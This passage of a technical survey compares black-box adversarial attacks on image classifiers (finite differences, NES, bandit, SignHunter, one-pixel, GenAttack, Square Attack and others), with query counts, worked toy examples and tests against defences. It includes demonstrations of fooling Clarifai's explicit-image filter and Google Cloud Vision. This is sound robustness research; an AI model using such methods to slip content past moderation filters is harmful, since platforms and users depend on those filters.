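| Full gradient, 1 step | 1,568 | 0.09 | 92.9% | 29.9% | 6.1 |
| Full gradient, 40 steps | 62,720 | 3.5 | 100% | 99.7% | 2.1 |
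| Groups of 8, 1 step | 196 | 0.01 | 61.5% | 15.9% | 6.0 |
| Groups of 8, 40 steps | 8,000 | 0.43 | 98.4% | 73.8% | 1.9 |

The grouped attack needs about a hundredth of ZOO's queries. The main paper gives a ratio of 192, but it counts 1.5 million queries for ZOO, twice the number in its supplement. The supplement's number matches ZOO's settings of 3,000 steps with 256 queries each. The two attacks also have different goals. ZOO keeps making queries after its first success to shrink the change, and it ends with the smallest L2 change in the table. An attacker who only needs to keep the change under a fixed limit can stop much earlier.

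On CIFAR-10, ten steps with groups of 8 took 7,680 queries per image and succeeded on 99% of images when any wrong class counted. Instead of using random groups, an attacker with data like the training set can estimate derivatives only along the directions in which that data varies most. For targeted attacks, this worked better than random grouping on MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10.

Estimated gradients worked about as well as real ones, even against defences. On an MNIST network trained on FGSM examples, a 40-step attack using finite differences fooled the model on 76.5% of digits, compared with 78.5% for the white-box version. On a network trained on multi-step examples, the finite-difference attack succeeded on 11.6% and the white-box attack on 11.0%. At least on small images, the black-box attacker's main disadvantage is the number of queries needed.

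Large groups can keep the number of queries low even for a large image. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a commercial model from the company Clarifai that flags explicit photographs. They used groups of 10,000 inputs and five steps, with ε at 16 brightness levels. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 inputs, which makes 20 groups, 40 queries per step and 200 queries in all. These settings fooled the model on 16 of 21 photographs. Using smaller groups and more steps on the remaining five raised the total to 20, at an average of 228 queries per success. The sample is small, and changing the settings for the failures inflates the success rate. Getting an explicit photograph past a filter is also much easier than making a model label a bagel as a grand piano.

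*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) argues that coordinate-wise estimation inherently takes queries in proportion to the input dimension, even with ZOO's savings. This is true if the attack estimates a separate derivative for each input. Grouping and enlarged perturbations require fewer derivatives, but they make the attack less precise. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reduces the work differently, by using finite differences to recover only the signs of the gradient, which are all that FGSM and PGD need.

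Most later attacks estimate the slope along random directions, changing every input at once instead of one at a time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*, compared the two approaches on 100 ImageNet photographs with equal queries per step. Plain coordinate descent, which changes one input at a time without ZOO's other techniques, succeeded about as often as the random-direction methods. However, it took an average of 240 steps to first succeed, against 159 to 179 for the others, and its squared L2 change was twice that of the best method. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, combined random directions with a smaller search space and cut ZOO's average number of queries by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

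## Estimating the gradient from random directions: NES and attacks that use image structure

Finite differences take 2d queries for a full gradient. An attacker can instead measure the loss after moving every input at once in a random direction. One such measurement gives little information about the gradient, but averaging a few dozen gives a rough estimate. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* estimates gradients this way, using natural evolution strategies (NES), a general optimisation method.

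### The NES estimator

The attacker draws a random vector u with one value per input, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They then query the model at two opposite points, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is small. The difference between the two losses shows how steeply the loss rises along u. The attacker multiplies u by this slope, repeats the procedure for n random vectors, and averages:

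∇L(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) · Σ (L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)) · uᵢ

Directions containing only 1 and −1 also work, and they make the arithmetic on the toy model easier. Along (1, 1, 1, 1) the score has a slope of 1.7, so the first pair of queries contributes (1.7, 1.7, 1.7, 1.7). Along (1, −1, 1, −1) the slope is 3.3, so the second pair contributes (3.3, −3.3, 3.3, −3.3). The average is (2.5, −0.8, 2.5, −0.8), while the true weights are (2, −1, 0.5, 0.2). After four queries, the estimate has the right sign for three of the four inputs. A sign step based on it flips the class at ε = 0.106, compared with 0.095 for the exact gradient.

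The opposite pairs matter because σ is so small. With σ = 0.001, a single query along (1, 1, 1, 1) returns a score of 0.3517. Dividing this by σ gives 351.7 instead of the slope of 1.7, because the score at x is much larger than the change. Subtracting the two scores in a pair cancels the score at x exactly.

On a curved loss, NES estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, which is the average loss over random points around x. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, prove that NES approximately follows the true gradient when σ is small and the number of random directions is unlimited. They do not determine what happens with the small numbers of directions that attackers use.

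The attack runs PGD with the estimated gradient. Each step uses 50 queries, in 25 pairs of opposite directions, with σ = 0.001.

### Three kinds of limited access

The 2018 experiments used Inception-v3 in three settings, with ε = 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and a randomly chosen target class for each photograph.

In the query-limited setting, the attacker sees all the class probabilities but can make only a limited number of queries. PGD with NES gradient estimates works in this setting without further changes.

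In the partial-information setting, the model returns scores for only its top few classes, so an attacker who starts from the original photograph can't see the target's score. The attack therefore starts from a photograph of the target class. It alternates between raising the target's probability with NES steps and moving the image as close to the original as it can while keeping the target among the top classes.

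In the label-only setting the model returns no scores, so the attack computes a substitute for the probability used in the partial-information attack. It adds slight random noise to the image 50 times and records how often the target appears among the returned labels and how high it ranks. A gradient estimate uses 50 points, each of which now needs 50 queries, for a total of 2,500.

At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for its model that flags explicit photographs. The last column gives the cost of the median attack at that price.

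| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The first two rows come from 1,000 photographs and the last from 100. The median query-limited attack took 231 gradient estimates, which together used about 2% of the queries needed for one full finite-difference gradient. The paper estimates that NES needs about 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but it does not compare them directly because ZOO minimises the L2 change and runs for a fixed number of steps.

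The partial-information attack also worked on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned scores for a varying number of labels and did not publish a list of its classes. Starting from a photograph of a dog, the attack produced an image that looked like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. This was a single demonstration, and it used twice the usual budget.

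### Why a rough estimate is enough

Fifty queries can't determine 268,203 derivatives, and the estimate gets worse as the number of inputs grows. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how accurate the gradient must be for an attack to work. They computed the true gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the inputs, and gave the rest random signs. One FGSM step at ε = 0.05 with these signs left more than 60% of the photographs misclassified.

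Half of the random signs were right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct. The effects of the random signs mostly cancel, so if the loss is roughly linear, the step raises it about as much as exact FGSM would with a fifth of the budget (ε = 0.01). In Carlini and Wagner's tests on Inception-v3, FGSM needed only 0.004 on average to cause a misclassification.

The 60% may include photographs that the network already got wrong. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* reports a similar experiment that counted only correctly classified images. Correct signs for the 30% of input coordinates with the largest derivatives were enough to fool networks on about 70% of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With an L2 budget, the success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were much lower.

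Ilyas and colleagues therefore define the *gradient estimation problem* as finding a unit vector that has the largest possible inner product with the true gradient, using a limited number of queries. The estimate can be wrong about most input features as long as this inner product is large enough.

### The best estimate when nothing is known

Each pair of queries measures the slope along a known direction, which gives one linear equation for the gradient. When there are fewer equations than inputs, infinitely many gradients fit them. The *least-squares* estimate is the shortest of these. On the toy model, the two measured slopes of 1.7 and 3.3 give (1.25, −0.4, 1.25, −0.4). This is half the NES estimate, so both lead to the same step.

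The two methods agree here because the two directions are perpendicular. Least squares corrects for any overlap between directions, while NES doesn't. With hundreds of thousands of inputs, random directions are almost perpendicular, so there is very little overlap to correct.

Ilyas and colleagues also prove a bound on the difference between the two estimates, but it is too loose to be of much use. For 100 queries and 300,000 inputs, it allows the estimates' inner products with the true gradient to differ by 1.25 times the gradient's squared length, although they can never differ by more than the squared length itself. The argument from perpendicular directions is more convincing.

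Standard results in statistics show that least squares has the smallest possible error among unbiased estimates when the measurement noise is random and nothing else is known about the gradient. NES is therefore close to optimal too, so processing the same measurements differently would not help much. One alternative, compressed sensing, can recover a long vector from few measurements if most of its entries are close to zero. Ilyas and colleagues found no such pattern in 5,000 gradients of Inception-v3, either in the raw pixels or after two standard transformations.

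### What the attacker does know

An attacker can do better than least squares by using a *prior*, which is information they have about the gradient before measuring it. Ilyas and colleagues identify two priors for images.

The first comes from the previous step. PGD moves the image only slightly each time, so the gradient changes little. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Even with much larger steps, they remained clearly correlated. NES doesn't use this similarity and starts each estimate from zero.

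The second comes from the image itself, where neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values and similar derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 photographs into square tiles and replaced the derivatives in each tile with their average. Even with fairly large tiles, the averaged gradient still pointed in much the same direction as the original. With tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, an attacker estimates about 7,500 values instead of 268,203. ZOO relies on the same similarity when it computes a small perturbation and enlarges it. Tiles have no direct counterpart in tables because the order of columns is arbitrary.

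### The bandit attack

In a *bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the payoff of that action. Ilyas and colleagues treat a guess at the gradient as the action and the slope of the loss along it as the payoff. Their attack keeps a current guess v, with one value per tile and colour, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction u and form two variants of the guess, v + δu and v − δu.
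2. Enlarge both variants to the size of the photograph, move the photograph a short way along each, and query the loss at both points.
3. Shift v towards the variant with the higher loss, in proportion to the difference.
4. Move the photograph one small step in the direction of v, project it back into the budget, and return to step 1 with the same v.

Each update takes two queries, while NES in this comparison made 100 queries before each step. The bandit attack's guess is poor at first but improves because the attack never resets v. On the toy model, where the gradient is the same everywhere, every new query would refine the same estimate.

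Ilyas and colleagues tested the attacks on 10,000 photographs with Inception-v3, counting any wrong class as a success and allowing at most 10,000 queries per photograph. These are the L∞ results:

| Attack | Average queries when successful | Failed | Average queries on the photographs where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Bandit, previous step only | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
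| Bandit, previous step and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

The first column leaves out failed attacks. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages are about 3,570 for NES, 2,730 for the bandit attack without tiles and 1,530 for the full version.

With an L2 budget, the full bandit attack failed on 15.5% of photographs and NES on 34.4%. The bandit attack also did better on ResNet-50 and, with an L∞ budget, on VGG-16. But with an L2 budget on VGG-16, it failed on 17.2% of photographs and NES on 11.6%. Ilyas and colleagues had chosen the settings for Inception-v3 and did not adjust them for the other networks.

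Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, get more out of each query by using the same answers to estimate a second gradient, that of the log-probability of the correct class. They use it to rescale each step according to how sensitive the model's output is in that direction. On Inception-v3 their attack averaged 582 queries, compared with 791 for the bandit attack and 1,325 for NES. Their ε of 0.2 was four times the usual budget, so these counts aren't comparable with the others in this section.

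### Estimating only the signs

FGSM and PGD need only the signs of the gradient. SignHunter, the attack in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, searches for these signs by divide and conquer. It starts with the same sign for every input and adds ε times these signs to the image. It then flips all the signs and undoes the flip unless the loss rises. It does the same with the first half of the inputs, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single inputs.

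On the toy model with ε = 0.1, the attacker wants the lowest score:

| Query | Signs tried | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +, +, +) | 0.52 | start |
| 2 | (−, −, −, −) | 0.18 | keep |
| 3 | (+, +, −, −) | 0.38 | undo |
| 4 | (−, −, +, +) | 0.32 | undo |
| 5 | (+, −, −, −) | 0.58 | undo |
| 6 | (−, +, −, −) | −0.02 | class flips |

The sixth query reaches the same point as FGSM. One-sided finite differences would have found all the signs in five queries, so halving saves no queries on four inputs. SignHunter needs at most four queries per input to match FGSM. On large images it usually succeeds with far fewer, because a single flip can correct thousands of signs. Each query also tests a complete candidate that uses the whole perturbation budget, while NES uses most of its queries only to measure slopes.

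To be certain of every sign in the gradient, an attacker would need at least d / log₂(d + 1) queries, even if each query returned the exact number of wrong signs. That is about 14,900 queries for a photograph at Inception-v3's input size. SignHunter needed an average of 579 queries to fool that network and failed on 2% of photographs. In the same test, the bandit attack averaged 1,010 queries and failed on 7%, and NES averaged 1,536 and failed on 26%.

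The paper's comparison probably overstates SignHunter's advantage on small images, because the bandit attack failed on 95% of CIFAR-10 images, which suggests poor settings. SignHunter is weaker with an L2 budget because it always changes every input value by the same amount. It still failed least often on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it failed on 23% of photographs, compared with 11% for the bandit attack.

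Halving ignores the contents of the image. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) studies gradients whose signs form blocks of neighbouring pixels, when the attacker sees only labels. In an image with d inputs, halving needs about log₂(d/b) rounds to reach a block of b inputs, or about 8 rounds for a block of 1,000 in a large photograph. A search that follows the runs of matching signs in a well-chosen starting direction needs fewer queries on average if only a few runs touch each block.

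### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Roith and colleagues reran NES on ImageNet using low-resolution perturbations enlarged to the size of each photograph. On Inception-v3, the attack failed on 1.6% of photographs, compared with 22.2% in the 2018 test. The setups differ in other ways, but the smaller search space probably explains much of the improvement. The average number of queries fell proportionally less, to 1,388.

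The paper's own method, *consensus-based optimisation*, keeps 50 candidate perturbations. It moves them towards a weighted average in which the best candidates count most, and adds random movement that shrinks as they come together. It averaged 417 queries. But it did worse than NES in targeted attacks on ImageNet.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes an attack called RIBA that reuses the results of every earlier query. For each photograph, it trains a very small neural network on these results to predict the loss of a perturbation. It then uses the predictions to improve its perturbations 120 times before querying the target again, which moves much of the work from the target to the attacker's own computer.

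The table lists the results for untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries. Krone and colleagues also tested Square Attack, the random-search attack in AutoAttack.

| Attack | Average queries when successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| NES, 2018 test | 1,735 | 22.2% |
| NES, low resolution | 1,388 | 1.6% |
| Bandit, previous step and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% |
| SignHunter | 579 | 2% |
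| Consensus-based optimisation | 417 | 1.5% |
| RIBA | 239 | 0.8% |
| Square Attack | 221 | 0.4% |

The experiments used different photographs and software, so small differences in the table mean little. RIBA and Square Attack ran on the same photographs, but their ranking depends on the statistic used. Square Attack had the lower median, 31 queries compared with 66, but on the hardest 5% of photographs it averaged 2,779 queries compared with RIBA's 2,069. On ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, RIBA had the lower median, 79 compared with 102, but the higher average, 311 compared with 204.

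*Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, reports that the strongest of these attacks need only dozens of queries per adversarial example. This matches the median query counts but not the averages, which are higher because a minority of photographs are difficult to attack.

### Robust models

Adversarially trained networks take more queries to fool, and the attack fails on many images. SignHunter attacked the networks from two public challenges with a limit of 5,000 queries per image, and on both it came within two percentage points of white-box PGD, which computes the gradient. Robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network was 47.2% under SignHunter and 45.7% under PGD with 200 steps. On the MNIST network it was 91.5% under SignHunter and 89.7% under PGD with 5,000 steps. SignHunter's successful attacks averaged 569 queries on CIFAR-10 and 233 on MNIST.

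Some defences stop only adversarial examples that come from other models. One ImageNet network was trained on examples computed on several other networks, and examples transferred from a substitute raised its error rate from 26.7% to only 33.4%. SignHunter raised it to 40.6% after 20 queries and to 90.8% after 1,000, at ε = 0.0625.

Krone and colleagues ran RIBA on one of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in a public ranking, with an ε of 8 brightness levels. It succeeded on 18% of images, the same share as white-box PGD with up to 10,000 steps, and the successful attacks averaged 1,117 queries. The test covered only 100 images, so a gap of a few percentage points between the attacks could have gone undetected.

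## Evolutionary and random search on images: one-pixel, GenAttack and Square Attack

ZOO, NES and the bandit attack use most of their queries to estimate the gradient of the loss. An attacker can avoid this by changing the image, querying the model, and keeping the change if the loss moves in the desired direction. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) lists gradient estimation and this kind of random search as the two common approaches in score-based attacks.

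Evolutionary attacks keep several candidate images, called the *population*, whereas random search keeps one. In each round, or *generation*, an evolutionary attack makes new candidates by altering or combining the old ones, scores each with a query, and drops those with worse scores, called *fitness*.

### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed a single pixel of each image by any amount. Their attack searches over only five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values, whereas an attack that can change a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to choose. Larger images still need only five numbers, but have more possible pixel positions. A 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the 227 × 227 images in their ImageNet test have 51,529.

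The attack searches with *differential evolution*. It starts with 400 random candidates, each a list of five numbers. To make a new candidate, it takes three others at random, a, b and c, and computes

new = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

If a = (10, 12, 200, 50, 30), b = (16, 20, 240, 90, 10) and c = (12, 14, 180, 70, 50), the new candidate is (12, 15, 230, 60, 10), which recolours the pixel at position (12, 15). The paper prints b + c instead of b − c, probably by mistake, since it calls the formula the usual one. The steps are large at first, when the candidates are far apart, and shrink as the population converges on a good pixel.

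Each new candidate competes only with its parent and replaces the parent if it has higher fitness. Weak candidates in unexplored parts of the image can therefore survive for a while. In a targeted attack, the fitness is the probability of the target class. Each generation takes 400 queries, and the attack runs for at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 queries.

Su and colleagues tested three networks on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on ImageNet:

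| Network | Any wrong class, Kaggle images | Chosen class, Kaggle images | Any wrong class, original images | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 19.82% | 22.60% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 23.15% | 35.20% | 12,400 |
| VGG-16 | 63.53% | 17.09% | 31.40% | 20,000 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | – | – | 16.04% | 25,600 |

The Kaggle images are a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with blur, rotation and stray pixels added, and the attack also ran on images the networks already misclassified. On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only correctly classified images, so the third column is the better guide. On the Kaggle images, an attack on "any wrong class" counted as a success if at least one of nine targeted attacks worked, so an attacker who tries all nine probably needs several times the average query count.

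Evolutionary search outperformed random search, but on some networks random search achieved much of the same success. Random changes to one pixel fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.70% of the Kaggle images and VGG-16 on 15.57%. The comparison may not be fair, because Su and colleagues give the random search's budget as 100 tries per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another. On a small image, an attacker could also try just the eight extreme colours at each of the 1,024 positions, which takes 8,192 queries, fewer than the evolutionary search used on average. The same sweep takes about 412,000 queries on a 227 × 227 photograph.

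The AlexNet attack was designed only to lower the probability of the correct class, and the winning wrong class had an average probability of 22.91%. The change to the single pixel was also large, averaging 123 to 158 of 255 brightness levels per colour. Changing three pixels instead of one raised the success rate on the Kaggle images to 86.53%.

*Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network that withstands the one-pixel attack may be vulnerable to the usual attacks, and vice versa. Among attacks that change few pixels, *Random Logit Scaling* names BruSLe (2024) as the current leader. BruSLe uses the results of its queries to learn which pixels to change.

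### GenAttack: breeding whole perturbations

Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, used a genetic algorithm to change every pixel within an L∞ budget and reach a chosen class. The population has only six members, which start as copies of the image with random noise. The fitness is the logarithm of the target's probability minus the logarithm of all the other classes' combined probability. Each generation has four steps:

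1. Query the model on every member, and stop if the best one has reached the target class.
2. Copy the best member unchanged into the next generation.
3. For each remaining place, pick two parents at random, with fitter members more likely to be picked, and build a child by taking each input value from one parent or the other. This is *crossover*.
4. Add random noise to some of the child's values, which is *mutation*, and clip the child to the budget.

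The toy model shows why crossover can work. With ε = 0.1, suppose one member changes the four inputs by (−0.1, −0.05, 0.05, 0) and another by (0.02, 0.1, −0.1, −0.05). Their scores are 0.225 and 0.23, so both are still in class 1. A child that takes x₁ from the first parent and the rest from the second scores −0.01, which flips the class. Another child might take x₁ from the second parent and the rest from the first and score 0.465, but selection would soon remove it.

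GenAttack's published crossover rule sets the probability of inheriting each pixel value from one parent to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitness. Fitness is negative while the target class has less than half the probability, so when both parents are in that range, the child inherits more from the worse one. The software presumably uses a different rule.

A larger population finds an example in fewer generations but uses more queries in each. Alzantot and colleagues chose a population of six after a test on 20 images. On ImageNet, they searched for noise on a 96 × 96 grid and enlarged it to the photograph's size, as ZOO does with its smaller grid. They also reduced the rate and size of the mutations whenever the best fitness stalled for 100 generations. These two changes cut the median from 97,493 queries to 11,081.

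These are the results for randomly chosen target classes, with median queries for successful attacks:

| Data | GenAttack: success and queries | ZOO: success and queries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 100%, 996 | 98%, 2,118,222 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.05 | 96.5%, 804 | 93.3%, 2,064,798 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3), ε = 0.05 | 100%, 11,081 | 18%, 2,611,456 |

The ratio of more than 2,000 on the small images overstates GenAttack's advantage over ZOO, because GenAttack stops at its first success and ZOO doesn't. The grouped finite differences of Bhagoji and colleagues are a fairer comparison. At the same ε on MNIST, GenAttack used about an eighth as many queries and reached the chosen class more often, though the two attacks were tested on different networks.

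GenAttack has a small advantage over NES on ImageNet. Alzantot and colleagues report a median of 14,737 queries for NES, 33% more than for GenAttack, but the median in the NES paper is only 4% higher than GenAttack's.

### Searching the corners of the budget

GenAttack can change each input value by any amount within the budget ε. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) searched only the corners of this allowed region, where every value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε. If the loss is linear, its maximum is at one of these corners, and FGSM finds it. Networks aren't linear, but when Moon and colleagues ran white-box PGD to the end on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most of the changes it found were also +ε or −ε.

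With d inputs there are 2ᵈ corners, so the attack builds one greedily. On the toy model with ε = 0.1, it could start by lowering all four inputs, which gives a score of 0.18. It then tries raising each input instead, one at a time. Raising x₂ takes the score to −0.02 and flips the class, while raising any of the others increases the score. This takes five queries in total.

On an image, the attack works with blocks of pixels, and two further ideas save queries:

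- It starts with blocks of 32 × 32 on a 256 × 256 grid, one set for each colour, which gives 192 blocks. If the attack hasn't succeeded after one pass, it splits each block into four and continues. Most attacks end before the blocks get small.
- It remembers how much each block raised the loss when last tried, and re-measures only the block at the top of the list. If that block is still the best, the attack accepts it without trying the others again.

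The second idea is safe only if a block's benefit shrinks as the attack changes other blocks, which isn't always true. Moon and colleagues give a two-pixel model in which the first change raises the loss by 0.57 and the second by 1.43, because the model starts out confident and its loss changes little at first. The shortcut still worked well in practice. After adding blocks, the attack removes any that no longer help.

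Moon and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs with Inception-v3, at ε = 0.05 and with at most 10,000 queries. Any wrong class counted as a success:

| Attack | Success | Average queries | Median queries | Average queries where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (white-box) | 99.9% | 20 | – | – |
| NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 900 | 1,660 |
| Bandit | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| Moon and colleagues | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |

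PGD's 20 queries are 20 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Counted in passes, the combinatorial search takes about 18 times as much computation as PGD, and NES takes about 41 times as much. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES averages about 3,300 queries and the combinatorial search about 860.

In the targeted test on 1,000 photographs, the combinatorial search succeeded on 99.9% with a median of 5,373 queries, about half of GenAttack's median. White-box PGD succeeded on all 1,000 in 200 steps.

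Black-box attacks fall further behind the white-box attack as the perturbation budget ε shrinks. At ε = 0.01, PGD still fooled Inception-v3 on 99.5% of photographs, while the combinatorial search fooled it on 81.3% and NES on 48.2%. When ε is small, an attacker needs to get most of the signs of the perturbation right, and 10,000 queries often aren't enough to find them.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, kept the corners but dropped the bookkeeping. Their L∞ attack starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with a random +ε or −ε in every colour. It then repeats these steps:

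1. Pick a square at a random position.
2. For each colour, draw +ε or −ε at random and set the change to that value across the whole square.
3. Query the model, and keep the new square if it narrows the gap between the correct class and the strongest wrong class. Otherwise restore the old values.

On a 299 × 299 photograph, the first squares are 67 pixels wide. They shrink on a fixed schedule, reaching 4 pixels after 8,000 queries, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. As in SignHunter, every query tests a complete candidate image.

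#### Why squares

A convolutional network slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. A filter's output can change most when all the pixels under it have changed. So if each query may change a fixed number of pixels, the best shape is the one that completely covers the most filter positions. With 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square covers 16 positions of a 3 × 3 filter, a 4 × 9 rectangle covers 14, and a 2 × 18 strip covers none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, is always best. The proof covers only the largest possible change in the first layer, so it supports using squares but doesn't guarantee that they fool the whole network.

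They also measured the effect of each choice on 1,000 photographs with ResNet-50, at ε = 0.05. No version failed on any photograph.

| Pixels changed in each query | Signs | Starting point | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | drawn for each pixel | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | drawn for each pixel | stripes | 153 | 15 |
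| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Changing a connected region with a single sign matters most, more than whether that region is a square or a rectangle. Even the crudest version, which changes scattered pixels, took fewer queries on average than the bandit attack, which averaged 727 on the same network and failed on 1.4% of photographs.

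On Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of photographs and averaged 197 queries, compared with 471 for SignHunter and 722 for the combinatorial search. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the starting stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs.

Random search doesn't always do this well. SimBA, another random-search attack, adds or subtracts a small step along one direction at a time. Krone and colleagues found that it averaged 1,567 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on about 15% of photographs. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to its small steps and its inability to undo a poor step later.

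An L2 limit is harder for Square Attack because a larger change in one part of the image leaves less room for changes elsewhere. The L2 version picks two windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed room to increase the change in the other. Against Inception-v3, it failed on 7.1% of photographs, while the bandit attack failed on 9.8%.

### Evolutionary attacks since 2022

Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022), in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*, combined evolutionary search with Square Attack's random search in QuEry Attack. It keeps 70 candidates, starts them all with Square Attack's stripes, mutates them with random squares, and uses crossover to swap stretches of pixels between parents. On 200 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, with changes limited to 6 brightness levels, it succeeded on 99.5% with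 a median of 276 queries, compared with 99.0% and 263 queries for Square Attack. With 70 candidates, 276 queries is only about four generations, so the stripes and squares may account for most of its success.

QuEry Attack looks much better than Square Attack in its CIFAR-10 comparison, but the Square Attack results are suspect. Square Attack fooled one network on 95.5% of images with a budget of 6 brightness levels, but on only 89.5% with a budget of 24. Any example within 6 levels is also within 24, so a well-configured attack should do at least as well with the larger budget. When Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on another CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 levels, it succeeded on every image and averaged 147 queries, compared with 107 for their own attack, RIBA.

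Using a population of candidate images did help in targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 tested by Roith and colleagues. Their consensus-based method needed 494 queries on average, compared with 840 for an evolution strategy that adapts the size of its random changes for each input and 1,823 for NES. All three succeeded on every image. The advantage did not hold for targeted attacks on ImageNet.

*Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (Nesmachnow and Toutouh, 2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to search the inputs of a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers into an image. The best success rates were 35% on handwritten digits and 75% on pictures of objects, well below those of the attacks that alter an existing image directly.

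The usual reason for keeping a population of candidates is to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) finds that the problem of computing the smallest adversarial noise has many separate local optima, and proposes it as a benchmark for evolutionary algorithms. Having many optima is only a problem if some are much worse than others, and PGD's 100,000 random starts ended at nearly the same loss. This may be why Square Attack does so well with a single candidate.

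A population has the practical advantage that the attacker can query all its members at once, whereas Square Attack must wait for each answer before choosing the next image. RIBA can also send queries in batches. On CIFAR-10, batches of eight cut its calls to the model from 107 to 24 but raised total queries to about 190. This is a good trade if network delay takes up most of the attacker's time.

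### Where search beats gradient estimation, and where it fails

Search has its clearest advantage when a model has masked gradients. ZOO's steps are so small that if a defence rounds pixel values before classification, the two images ZOO compares usually become identical and the estimated derivative is zero. GenAttack changes pixels by a large part of the budget, enough to cross the rounding steps. On ImageNet it succeeded on 95% of photographs against rounding and 89% against JPEG compression, though with three times the usual budget against JPEG. ZOO succeeded on 8% and 0%. A gradient estimator with wider steps would probably do better than ZOO, so step size may matter more than the choice between search and estimation.

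Andriushchenko and colleagues tested two MNIST networks on which PGD is unreliable. One was adversarially trained against L∞ changes, and they attacked it with L2 changes of up to 2.5. The other used *logit squeezing*, which trains the network to keep its logits small, and they attacked it with L∞ changes of up to 0.3. The table gives the robust accuracy left after each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

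| Attack | Adversarially trained, L2 | Logit squeezing, L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| PGD, many starts | 36.0% (100 starts) | 5.0% (10,000 starts) |
| SignHunter | 94.9% | 65.7% |
| Bandit | 32.4% | 37.3% |
| Square Attack | 2.4% | 2.6% |

A single run of Square Attack did better than thousands of runs of a white-box attack, which explains its place in AutoAttack.

Defences that add randomness increase the number of queries a search needs. One such defence deletes half the pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Against this defence, GenAttack had to query each candidate 32 times and average the results, which raised its median on CIFAR-10 to about 188,000 queries. It succeeded on 70% of images with three times the usual budget.

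Search does no better than gradients against a truly robust model. Square Attack reduced the accuracy of a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.25%, while the best white-box attacks reduced it to 88.13%. Square Attack needed 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or a million queries for each digit it failed to get misclassified.

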